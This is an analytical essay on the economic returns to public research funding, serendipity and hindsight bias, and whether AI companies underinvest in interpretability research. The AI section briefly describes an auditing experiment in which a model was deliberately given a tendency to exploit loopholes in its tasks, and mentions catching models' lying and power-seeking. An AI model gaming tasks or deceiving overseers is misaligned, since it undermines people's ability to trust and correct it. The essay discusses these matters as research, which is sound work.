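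The results were almost the same when they put back the 46 changes they had excluded, so short-term economic conditions were probably not distorting the estimate. It is harder to rule out a slower influence, which is that Congress might fund research more generously when new technologies already look promising and productivity might have risen anyway. Share prices and past productivity are reasonable ways to allow for this, but investors don't know everything that scientists and officials know.

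### Two methods at the Congressional Budget Office

In July 2026 the Congressional Budget Office published *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways to estimate the effects of research spending. It applies both to a hypothetical policy that adds $30 billion a year for nondefence research from 2027 to 2036, an increase of about a third over current government spending.

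The first method treats research much as the office treats roads. Spending adds to a stock of knowledge, which raises productivity but depreciates over time. Campbell and colleagues took the effect on productivity mainly from Fieldhouse and Mertens. They rejected the standard depreciation rate of 16 per cent a year because it measures how fast a discovery loses its value to its owner, while other people may go on building on it. Instead, they estimated a rate of about 7 per cent a year from how quickly inventors stop citing old patents.

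The second method starts from what the money buys. About 54 per cent of nondefence research spending pays for people and the rest for things such as equipment and buildings. Extra researchers raise productivity, but the number of researchers stays higher only while the funding lasts. Training new PhDs has a more lasting effect.

The two methods give similar results by 2036, but by 2056 the economy's capacity is about 0.3 per cent larger under the first method and 0.1 per cent larger under the second. If the government borrows the money, each dollar spent on research adds $5.15 to GDP over 30 years by the first method and $1.98 by the second, after discounting at 7 per cent. The office currently gives the methods equal weight, which gives a central estimate of $3.57.

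In *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, a research agenda for the Federation of American Scientists, Mohsin (2026) complains that the evidence produces "wildly different estimates depending on the methods and available data". The table compares the main estimates.

| Estimate | Research covered | Discount rate | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
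| Jones and Summers, baseline | All American research | 5% | $13.3 |
| Jones and Summers, counting all capital | All American research | 5% | $4.0 |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Nondefence, government | 7% | $7.4 |
| Campbell and colleagues, knowledge stock | Nondefence, federal | 7% | $5.2 |
| Campbell and colleagues, people and equipment | Nondefence, federal | 7% | $2.0 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Jones and Summers include private research, and Fieldhouse and Mertens count benefits indefinitely, while the budget office stops counting after 30 years. But the estimates in the last two rows use the same policy, period and discount rate, and still differ by a factor of 2.6.

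Mohsin also objects that studies rarely, if ever, rigorously establish what would have happened without the funding. This is a fair criticism of Jones and Summers, who assume that without American research there would be no American growth, even though other countries would keep making discoveries. It is less fair to Fieldhouse and Mertens, whose method is designed to estimate what would have happened without the funding. Mohsin adds that most studies leave out social and environmental benefits, which would make their estimates of the returns too low.

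The budget office's two methods provide only a limited check on each other. Campbell and colleagues say that both rely heavily on Fieldhouse and Mertens, the only source they know of for how federal funding changes the total number of researchers in the economy. They also note that most of the variation behind those estimates came from NASA funding, which made up only about 13 per cent of nondefence research spending in 2024. If a dollar of NIH funding has a different effect from a dollar of NASA funding, the estimates may not apply to the current budget.

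The two teams also disagree about whether research pays for itself through higher tax revenue, which it can fail to do even when it is an excellent investment for the country. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that the government breaks even in the long run if it collects at least 9 cents in tax on each extra dollar of GDP, which it easily does. Campbell and colleagues find that borrowing a dollar for research adds $2.32 to deficits over 30 years, mainly because faster growth and more debt raise the interest on all government debt. If the government instead cuts other spending to pay for the research, deficits rise by only 11 cents.

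### Gains that go abroad

National statistics leave out gains in other countries. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to productivity in 69 foreign economies from 1980 to 2019. An increase in American research funding equal to 1 per cent of the federal government's research capital raised foreign productivity by about 1 per cent after 12 years. As in the United States, the effect came mostly from nondefence research. The estimated worldwide return is roughly twice the domestic one.

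Most of the foreign gain was in economies outside the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. De Souza and colleagues think the likeliest channels are openly published science, trade in machinery, and poorer countries skipping older technologies. This is plausible and resembles Stokes's account of how Japan grew on discoveries made elsewhere. However, 40 years is a short period for measuring a 12-year lag, and many poorer countries opened their economies and grew quickly for other reasons during those years. De Souza and colleagues call their estimate of the worldwide return a rough calculation. It does not independently confirm the domestic figure, because Fieldhouse and Mertens worked on both and the evidence is of the same kind.

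If the estimate is about right, a government that cares only about its own citizens should base its research spending on the domestic return, which already looks high. A government that cares about people everywhere should spend more, but it also has reason to ask other countries to share the cost.

### Nondefence, basic and curiosity-driven

On average, 34 cents of each federal nondefence research dollar goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each privately funded research dollar. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that this may be one reason why public research seems to earn a higher return than private research. Another possible reason they mention is the government's efforts to pass discoveries on to companies. They did not estimate a separate return for basic research.

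In the RAND working paper *The Composition of Federal R&D Spending and U.S. Productivity Growth*, Sytsma and Scott (2026) tracked productivity after changes in the composition of federal research spending, using the same statistical technique as Fieldhouse and Mertens. They found that increases in basic research brought the greatest returns, mainly through total factor productivity. This agrees with the premium for basic research that Griliches found inside companies and with Akcigit and colleagues' model of France, and it is the most direct national evidence that basic research has higher returns than other kinds.

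This kind of estimate is hard to interpret, though, because the mix of spending does not change at random. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that when nondefence funding surges, money for development falls back after ten years or so while money for basic research stays high. The basic share therefore tends to rise at about the time the whole surge, including its applied work and development, starts to raise productivity. Separating the effect of the basic share from that of the surge would be difficult even with many surges, and there have been only a few.

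None of these studies separates research that scientists chose for themselves from research that a sponsor wanted. American statistics on basic research include both, since they follow the OECD's definition. Fieldhouse and Mertens say that most of the funding changes they examined were "mission-oriented", with goals such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from heart disease. The National Science Foundation, whose grants are probably closest to curiosity-driven research, accounted for $6.9 billion, or about 8 per cent, of the government's $88.9 billion in spending on nondefence research in 2024. Even a very high or very low return on its grants would barely change the total return.

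The NASA results are a partial test of whether having a practical goal lowers the return on research. When Fieldhouse and Mertens used only changes in NASA's funding, productivity rose by about as much as when they excluded NASA, though the gain took longer to arrive. NASA, which worked toward a specific goal with a deadline, seems to have benefited the economy about as much as the other civilian agencies, which include the NIH and the National Science Foundation. The comparison is imprecise, and a study of patents that Fieldhouse and Mertens cite points somewhat the other way, with larger benefits from inventions funded by the NIH and the National Science Foundation than from those funded by NASA. But most of the NIH's money also has a practical purpose, so neither result shows that researchers do better without one.

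A direct test would need a national data series that records who chose the research questions. UKRI's funding category for curiosity-driven research comes closest, but it began only in April 2026. If the lag in Britain is similar to the American one, the effects of the first year's funding will not be measurable until the mid-2030s at the earliest.

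## Serendipity stories and the projects they leave out

National statistics don't record who chose the research questions, so people who want scientists to choose their own often argue from individual discoveries. The Golden Goose Award celebrates such discoveries. Jim Cooper, a congressman from Tennessee, conceived it to teach Congress and the public about the value of basic research, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. One award went to Thomas Brock and Hudson Freeze, whose discovery of a bacterium in a hot spring later helped scientists copy DNA. Cooper argued that Congress should not abandon research funding "only because we can't predict how the next miracle will happen".

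Stories like this one show that research can have unplanned benefits. To judge whether the stories support undirected funding, we need to know what each person was looking for, who paid for the work, and how many similar projects came to nothing.

### The bacterium from Yellowstone

In 1964 Brock, a microbiologist, stopped at Yellowstone National Park during a long drive and came across a ranger giving a talk beside a hot pool where blue-green algae were growing. He wondered how anything could live there. The National Science Foundation gave him a three-year grant to study the springs (Bates, *Biotechnology sector materializes from Yellowstone hot springs*, on the agency's website). He and Freeze, an undergraduate, isolated the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus*, which thrives at 65 to 70 °C. On the Pleasant Valley Conservancy's website (2017), Brock called the work basic research, and he had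 no use for the bacterium in mind.

The bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* became useful through the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes millions of copies of a stretch of DNA. Each cycle heats the DNA to separate its two strands, and then an enzyme called a polymerase builds a new partner for each strand. The heat destroys most polymerases, but the bacterium's polymerase, known as Taq, survives.

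In Bates's account, scientists at the Cetus Corporation isolated Taq in 1976, and Kary Mullis of Cetus then used it to create PCR. According to other accounts, PCR came first. Buguliskis, an editor at *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News*, writes that Mullis came up with the idea while trying to perfect the manufacture of short strands of DNA. Cetus built a machine in 1985 that moved the tubes between hot and cold water baths, but somebody still had to add fresh enzyme after every cycle, according to The Scientist. The original enzyme also worked best at 37 °C, which is too cool for the reaction to target DNA precisely, so it copied a lot of the wrong DNA. The Scientist's *A Not-So-Simple Idea* describes how David Gelfand and Susanne Stoffel of Cetus purified Taq to make the technique work. The Cetus team reported in *Primer-directed enzymatic amplification of DNA with a thermostable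 DNA polymerase* (1988) that Taq greatly simplified PCR and made it more specific.

The discovery of the bacterium therefore came from publicly funded, curiosity-driven research. A company paid for the development of PCR itself, and its scientists turned the bacterium into a tool to solve an urgent problem. NSF's *PCR* traces the whole biotechnology sector back to the hot-spring research, which gives the grant too much credit because Taq improved a method that already existed.

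Without Brock, the improvement would probably still have come, but later. *Complete genome sequence of the thermophilic Thermus sp. CCB_US3_UF1* reports that other scientists isolated two strains of a related species in Japan a few years after him. Relatives of the bacterium also live in hot-water heaters, according to *Complete Genome Sequence of Thermus aquaticus Y51MC23*. But nobody can say how long the delay would have been, and Cetus did benefit from having a well-described bacterium to turn to, just as the engineers in the Materials Advisory Board's cases benefited from existing knowledge.

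### Four kinds of luck

People use "serendipity" to mean several different things. Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, sorted them by whether the researcher was trying to solve a particular problem and which problem the discovery solved. He drew his examples largely from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton.

| Yaqub's name | Was there a target? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
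| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Pfizer was developing Viagra for angina |
| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat, then let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Bushian | No | A problem people already had | Wilhelm Röntgen was tinkering with another scientist's experiment when he noticed X-rays |
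| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | Hans Christian Ørsted saw an electric current move a compass needle, years before anyone built a telegraph |

The discovery of *Thermus aquaticus* was Stephanian, because nobody needed an enzyme for PCR in the 1960s. Mullis's idea for PCR is closer to Walpolian, since he was working on something else for his employer. Gelfand and Stoffel's work was not serendipitous, because they found what they were looking for where they expected to find it.

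Only the Bushian and Stephanian kinds directly support undirected funding. The Walpolian and Mertonian kinds come from directed research, so targeted funding can also benefit from serendipity. The medical patents that came from NIH funding for a different disease are a well-measured example of the Walpolian kind. Yaqub concluded that serendipity doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for untargeted research or weaken the case for targeted research.

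Serendipity strengthens Nelson and Arrow's case for public funding of research. A company may be unable to use, or even understand, an unexpected result that another company can use. The gap between the private and social returns is then larger than if competitors only copied the result the company wanted. This argument also applies to directed research, and Yaqub concluded from it that agencies with a mission should have a broad remit.

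Some discoveries move to a different row of the table when we consider who paid for the research. In 1879 the chemist Constantin Fahlberg noticed that his sandwich tasted unusually sweet, so he went back to his laboratory, tasted everything on his bench and found saccharin in a beaker that had boiled over. Yaqub classed this as Bushian because Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar. But a sugar importer had set up the research programme, which makes the work look much more directed.

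The classification of other discoveries depends on how long a period we consider. Roy Plunkett, a chemist at Du Pont, discovered Teflon while looking for a non-toxic refrigerant. It was too expensive to be useful, so at first it was a solution without a problem. A few years later, the builders of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that could resist a corrosive gas, and Teflon became the solution to a different problem from Plunkett's. Non-stick pans came later still. Under either classification, Teflon was not a product of undirected research.

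Nobody knows how common each kind is. Yaqub required only that his examples be plausible. Merton wrote reminders in the margins of his notes to check whether such anecdotes were authentic, but he never managed to do most of these checks. Even with reliable counts, we would also need to know how many directed and undirected projects there had been.

### Ten discoveries and an unknown number of failures

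Suppose that ten undirected projects each led to a discovery worth 50 times the cost of one project, and that the other projects produced nothing of value. Funders would have at least broken even if they had paid for 500 projects or fewer. If they had paid for 1,000, they would have gotten back half of what they spent, and if they had paid for 2,000, a quarter. The stories of the ten discoveries would be the same in every case, so they can't show whether the funding paid off.

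This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by its successes because the failures are out of sight. The Golden Goose Award has this bias built in, because its criteria, as eCALS reports, require "significant human and economic benefits". Its name is a play on the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave to public spending he considered wasteful. Those awards were no better as a sample, because a collection of studies that sound silly can't show the return on research either.

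Serendipity stories also leave out successes that went to plan. Suppose funders also paid for 1,000 directed projects, and 100 of them achieved their goals, each with a result worth 8. The return is 0.8 per project, higher than either figure for undirected research. But none of these projects would produce a story about luck, so someone who learned about science only from such stories would conclude that the undirected projects had done better.

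### Remembering what nobody knew

Memory also distorts the stories. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students read 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some also read that one of the four had happened. The outcome varied by group, so most of these students read something false.

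Students who didn't know the outcome of the Gurka war gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Across six versions of the experiment, a reported outcome always seemed more likely to the students who had read about it, by an average of 11 percentage points. Reading the outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those who had read of a British victory thought it much more relevant that British officers had learned caution after their early defeats.

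Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome about 9 points higher than students who had not been told it. When he asked a third group to guess how uninformed students had answered, the gap was again about 9 points.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, found a similar bias in people's memories of their own predictions. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they had. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months. For events they believed had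 not happened, 57 per cent tended to remember giving lower chances than they had, which is not clearly different from guessing.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful replication from 2021 with 890 participants and failed ones from 2024 and 2025. The 2021 study repeated the experiment most relevant here, in which students tried to ignore what they knew.

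Hindsight bias makes successful research look more foreseeable than it was. It now seems obvious that an enzyme from a hot spring would be useful for reactions that need heat. A scientist whose work turned out to be useful may honestly remember having had the use in mind. To a lesser extent, a reviewer who had high hopes for a failed project may remember having doubted it. Both errors make picking winners seem easier than it is, which makes directed funding look better. Survivorship bias in these stories makes undirected funding look better, and we can't assume that the two biases cancel out.

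Scientists also have reasons to misreport luck. Yaqub notes that some play it down because they don't want their achievement to look like an accident. Grant proposals can make discoveries look luckier than they were, because an applicant may have foreseen several possible uses and mentioned only the one most likely to win funding.

### Comparing plans with results

The best way to avoid these problems is to use what people wrote down before they knew the result, and two studies came close to this. The National Science Board (1977), which governs the National Science Foundation, asked researchers in astronomy, chemistry, earth sciences and mathematics to list the most significant advances in their fields since about 1955. Its staff kept the 85 that at least two people had named, then telephoned the scientists responsible to ask whether they had expected the advance when they applied for funding.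 They got answers for 65 of the advances.

| How the advance related to the funding | Advances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal referred explicitly to the expected advance | 28 | 43% |
| The money was for broad research in the same area | 26 | 40% |
| The money was for something unrelated | 11 | 17% |

The report's summary rounds the 43 per cent up to "about half". Most of the advances were not in the plan the funder approved, but 83 per cent came from money intended for the right area. This is evidence for giving scientists room to change direction within a field, and weaker evidence against funders choosing the field. The figures also concern advances in science, which may be easier to foresee than their practical uses.

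The Board's figures depend on memory, so hindsight bias may have inflated the 43 per cent. They also leave out proposals whose promised advances never came.

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2003) counted failures as well as successes. The researchers searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for articles that clearly promised a new treatment or a way to prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each promise by October 2002.

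| Stage reached | Findings out of 101 |
|---|---|
| Tested in at least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a positive result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Widely used | 1 |

These promises were published before anyone knew the outcome, so neither hindsight nor survivorship bias explains the result. More time would probably not have changed it much, because findings that had led to no human study within 10 to 12 years rarely led to one later. Scientists in the best journals were usually wrong when they predicted uses for their basic research, at least within 20 years.

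This is a reason for funders to distrust promises in grant applications, but not to ignore expected uses. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did not follow articles without such promises. If one in 1,000 of those led to a widely used treatment, the promising articles did ten times as well. The study also did not count uses the scientists had not foreseen, which matter most to defenders of undirected research.

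The strongest predictor of a clinical trial was a company's involvement in the original research. Findings with an industry author reached trials about eight times as fast. Ioannidis suggested in *Materializing research promises* that companies mostly develop research they took part in from the start rather than promising work done elsewhere. Companies may also have joined the projects closest to being useful. Either way, basic research reached patients more often when someone who wanted to use it was involved early.

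### Can reviewers see what is coming?

The Board found only one case in which the Foundation had turned down a proposal that later led to one of the 85 advances. The proposal was to use a computer to solve the four-colour problem, the question of whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring countries match. The Foundation rejected it partly because a solution seemed unlikely to influence the rest of mathematics. The applicants then solved the problem using their university's computers.

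One mistake in 85 is weak evidence of good judgement, because the other scientists whose advances the Foundation had not funded said they had never applied, as they had enough money from elsewhere. Reviewers therefore had few chances to make a mistake. If a scientist gave up after a rejection, the advance never happened and could not appear on the list, which is survivorship bias again.

The NIH evidence on grant scores is better than serendipity stories because it includes grants that led nowhere. It suggests that reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but can't rank proposals of similar quality.

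Even modest foresight is valuable. In the earlier example with 2,000 undirected projects, suppose reviewers could identify a half that contained seven of the ten discoveries. Funding only that half would still lose money, but it would raise the return from 0.25 to 0.35 and free the money saved for other uses.

These reviewers were mainly judging scientific merit, which in Project Retrosight had little to do with benefits to patients. A different experiment would have to test whether reviewers can predict use when they try.

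### A few very large payoffs

Defenders of undirected research can accept all this and reply that a few discoveries are valuable enough to justify the cost of everything else. Yaqub suggests that the size of lucky discoveries may matter more than how often they happen. In one of his examples, William Perkin was trying to make artificial quinine and made a synthetic dye instead. Dyes that stuck to bacteria gave Paul Ehrlich the idea of using chemicals to kill germs, and the search for such chemicals led to the first sulfa drugs and contributed to the development of antibiotics. An average over a few hundred ordinary projects would miss a benefit that large.

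Cetus sold its PCR patent for $300 million, enough to fund 3,000 grants of $100,000, and that price does not include the benefits to laboratories and patients. Only part of PCR's value can be credited to Taq, and only part of Taq's to Brock, but a small share of such a large benefit can still exceed the cost of many grants.

The arithmetic supports the reply. If the 2,000 projects return 0.25 each, and on average one project in 2,000 also leads to something worth 5,000, the expected return is 2.75 per project and the programme is an excellent investment. But, as with Retrosight, a study can easily miss the rare success. Any set of 2,000 projects has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such discovery, in which case it will appear to return 0.25. A study would need about 6,000 projects for a 95 per cent chance of including one. Retrosight had 29, and Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues had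 101.

So a low average in a small study doesn't refute the reply. But nobody can confirm it without larger studies, and it would excuse any amount of failure. The reply also doesn't favour undirected research in particular. Perkin was looking for a drug, and the chemists who found the sulfa drugs had been hired to test dyes against disease. If directed research leads to huge successes just as often, the reply justifies spending more on both kinds of research.

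To settle the question, researchers would need a complete list of projects, including the failures, with the cost of each and a record, made at the time, of who chose the research question and what use they expected. They would have to follow the projects for at least 30 years and add up the value of the results, not just count them.

The 365,380 NIH grants that Li and colleagues studied are the nearest thing to such a list. Researchers could weight each drug by the years of healthy life it has added and divide that value among the grants behind it. If one grant in 2,000 leads to a huge benefit, about 180 of them should do so, roughly 140 proposed by scientists and 45 requested by the NIH. Researchers could then detect a difference of about 40 per cent or more between the two groups' success rates, but not a smaller one. A fair comparison would also need near-random differences in funding,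 like the windfalls that Azoulay and colleagues used. Even then, the results would apply only to curiosity-driven research in medicine, not to work such as a microbiologist's study of what lives in a hot spring.

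## Whether AI companies underinvest in understanding their models

The company that owns an AI model can pay scientists to study it, so the case for outside funding depends on whether the company will pay for enough research. Nelson and Arrow's argument predicts that it won't if it can't keep other companies from using the results and its own share of the benefit doesn't cover the cost. These conditions hold for some interpretability research but not all.

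### What rivals can copy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the main funders of interpretability research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described one of the field's main results in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Most single neurons in a language model respond to a mix of unrelated concepts, but researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found that sparse autoencoders, a technique borrowed from signal processing, could pick out combinations of neurons that match a single concept. Anthropic used them to find more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion.

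Any company can use the technique on its own models, but it would have to pay for its own list of concepts, because the list of 30 million describes only Claude 3 Sonnet. The theory therefore predicts that companies will spend too little on general methods. Examining a particular model resembles a manufacturer testing its own product, so the theory gives less reason to expect too little spending there.

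Companies can keep some results to themselves. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal company data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. This shows that the company can keep results secret when it wants to, but not that it hides its interpretability research, because the redacted evidence concerned how fast it is improving its models.

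Employees also take secrets with them when they leave, as Arrow pointed out. Chris Olah led one of the first systematic attempts to explain everything a neural network does. He began the work at Google, continued it at OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic.

### Who bears the loss

When a model makes frequent small mistakes, customers notice and may leave, so the company bears much of the cost. It may bear only a small part of the cost of a rare disaster, however. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, one of its models could cause a disaster costing the world $10 trillion, and $100 million of research would lower the chance of that disaster by 0.01 percentage points. The research is worth $1 billion to the world, ten times its cost. But shareholders can lose no more than the $200 billion the company is worth, so the research is worth only $20 million to them, and they would turn it down.

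The people who run the company might still approve it, since they would suffer from the disaster too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public. The founders also hold just over half of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. These arrangements let them spend money on safety that a conventional company would not, but don't commit them to any amount. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

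### What a company gets for its money

A company that pays for interpretability research gets some of the benefits directly. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The experiment suggests that the tools help with debugging, but it doesn't show that they were necessary to find the flaw.

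Companies may also be able to sell explanations. Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that market. He wrote that Anthropic planned to try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" in industries that value explanations, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. Investors have made a similar bet. Goodfire, a startup that develops interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among its backers.

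A reputation for safety helps with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once those recruits told them so. He also said that other companies could adopt safety techniques that Anthropic published. If publishing attracts recruits, a company can benefit from giving a method away, which weakens the usual argument for underinvestment, that a company gains nothing from what its rivals learn. But Amodei has an interest in this account, and recruits may reward visible practices more than slow research with no results to show.

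Rules could give companies a much stronger incentive to understand their models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models, based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Under such a rule, a company that neglected this work could not train its next model. But the proposal is voluntary, and depending on how the milestones were written, a company might meet them with monitors that flag bad behaviour, even if nobody could explain how the model works.

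### Haste

Competition discourages companies from investing in understanding their models. Anthropic's early position statement, *Core views on AI safety*, warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy AI, and listed interpretability among the research directions the company was most excited about. Within the same fortnight in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). METR estimated that by the autumn Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei had called for a slowdown while METR was collecting its evidence (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus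 as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself.

Rapid development gives a company less reason to fund slow research, because a result that arrives in eight years can't help with a model the company will replace within months. In 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he feared that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The research might then come too late to help society as well. Rapid development alone is therefore weak evidence that companies should spend more on long-term understanding, and better evidence for slowing down to give the research time to become useful. Amodei made a similar argument when he suggested that democracies could use part of any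 lead over China to strengthen interpretability.

### How much companies spend

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reported how the company divides its computing power. Safety work accounted for about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research done by AI accounted for about 12 per cent.

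The 6 per cent is one company's estimate for one week, and it covers all safety work, so interpretability could account for almost none of it or most of it. Computing power may also be a poor measure of interpretability research. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic tracks computing power partly because outsiders can verify it. But Amodei says that many parts of interpretability don't need huge amounts of it, so a team could have a large share of the researchers and a small share of the chips.

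A small share also doesn't prove underinvestment, since nobody knows what the right share would be. The company did say it would expect its measurements to change if AI companies coordinated on slowing down. One would expect this if competition influences how a company uses its resources, but the company was referring to several measurements and didn't specify that safety's share would rise.

Other disclosures are vaguer. When Anthropic raised money in the spring of 2026, it listed safety and interpretability research among the uses, along with computing power and new products, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post. Amodei wrote in a 2025 essay that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and aimed to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to allocate more resources to it, but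 gave no figure for any of the three companies.

### What publications can show

Publications are easier to count than budgets. In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Lennart Finke used a language model to judge from titles whether 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The share about safety had been rising at OpenAI and had clearly fallen at Anthropic.

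Readers found two problems with Finke's analysis. His program missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, which might explain some or all of the fall. A more basic problem is that companies rarely publish research that would improve competitors' models, so safety's share of published work is probably higher than its share of all work, and nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

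The reader who made the second point added that many companies still publish safety work, including work that is commercially useful. This fits Amodei's account, in which a company gains from being seen to share, though large companies in general have retreated from publishing science. Outsiders can't see whether companies hold back the interpretability results that would be most useful to a competitor. If they do, several companies may be paying to discover the same thing.

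### Outside money

Public and charitable funding is easier to find but is rarely for interpretability alone. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, which lets academics study the internals of large open models they couldn't afford to run. Early in 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications for about $40 million in grants across 21 areas of technical AI safety, several of which concerned models' internals. That summer Britain's AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project with £15 million to fund work on many subjects, including interpretability. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a government programme on interpretability, control and robustness but didn't set a budget.

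These sums are small beside the companies' own spending. If a company put $1 billion of computing power into research, a 6 per cent share would be worth $60 million, more than the whole Open Philanthropy call. Outside money can still matter if it pays for things that companies don't. A grant for a general method, published for everyone, is less likely to replace private spending than a grant to build a monitor for a commercial product, which mostly saves a company money it had reason to spend anyway. Amodei considers interpretability a good fit for academics because it has "the flavor of basic science", though he complained that parts of academia had resisted it.

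### Safer models and deeper understanding

Evidence that AI companies spend too little on making their models safe is often used to support the claim that they spend too little on open-ended research to understand them, but companies can underinvest in one and not the other. Suppose another $10 million spent on monitoring a model would prevent $40 million of harm, of which only $8 million would have fallen on the company. The company doesn't spend the money, and society loses. Suppose also that another $10 million spent on open-ended research would bring everyone combined only $6 million in benefits. The company doesn't spend that either, and it is right not to. An outsider would see the company neglecting both kinds of research for the same selfish reason, even though only monitoring deserves more money.

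Nelson and Arrow expected companies to underinvest most in the most general research, which is a separate reason to worry about open-ended research into how models work. But the share of a benefit that a company captures doesn't show how large the whole benefit is. Justifying more spending would require estimating the value of this research, including how likely it is to produce results in time, and comparing it with what other safety work would achieve for the same money.

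AI companies can spend on safety without spending on research. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by pointing to decisions such as holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. Those decisions may have cost a great deal of revenue without adding to anyone's understanding of neural networks. A company can also keep funding interpretability while spending less on open-ended work, as Anthropic's interpretability team indicated in December 2026 when it turned towards work that could bring benefits within 18 months.

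The remedies differ too. Making companies liable for the harm their models do would lead them to count losses they now ignore. They would then reduce those losses in whatever way cost least, which might be better monitoring, stricter testing or a slower release, and would invest in deeper understanding only if it were the best value. Someone who wants that understanding for its own sake, or who thinks it will matter in ways nobody can foresee, would have to fund it directly.

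Amodei's essay doesn't quite make the second claim either. He wants something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings. This is among the most ambitious goals in interpretability, but its purpose is to catch lying, power-seeking and other faults before models become too powerful. In the OECD's terms, this is closer to oriented research, which a sponsor funds to solve a problem.

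### The figures that are missing

The most useful missing figures are the money, staff and computing power each company devotes to each kind of safety research, with open-ended interpretability counted separately from tools built for a particular purpose. No company seems to publish these. It would also help to know how much interpretability research stays unpublished, and how much of the work funded by public grants would have been done by companies anyway.

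Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system that could help show whether AI companies underinvest in understanding their models, though they designed it to verify a slowdown. Companies would log all their computing work and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Each report would also describe around 30 projects that don't improve capabilities, picked at random in proportion to the computing power they use.

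If interpretability accounted for a tenth of that computing power, a typical report would describe three interpretability projects, but anything from one to six would be unsurprising. A single report would therefore give only a rough estimate of the share. A year of reports would describe about 780 projects, enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points.

The estimate would still be too low, because Dean and Larsen count research as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. They acknowledge that the line is hard to draw. Their count would leave out interpretability research that helped engineers build a better model, which is also the research a company has the strongest private reason to fund.

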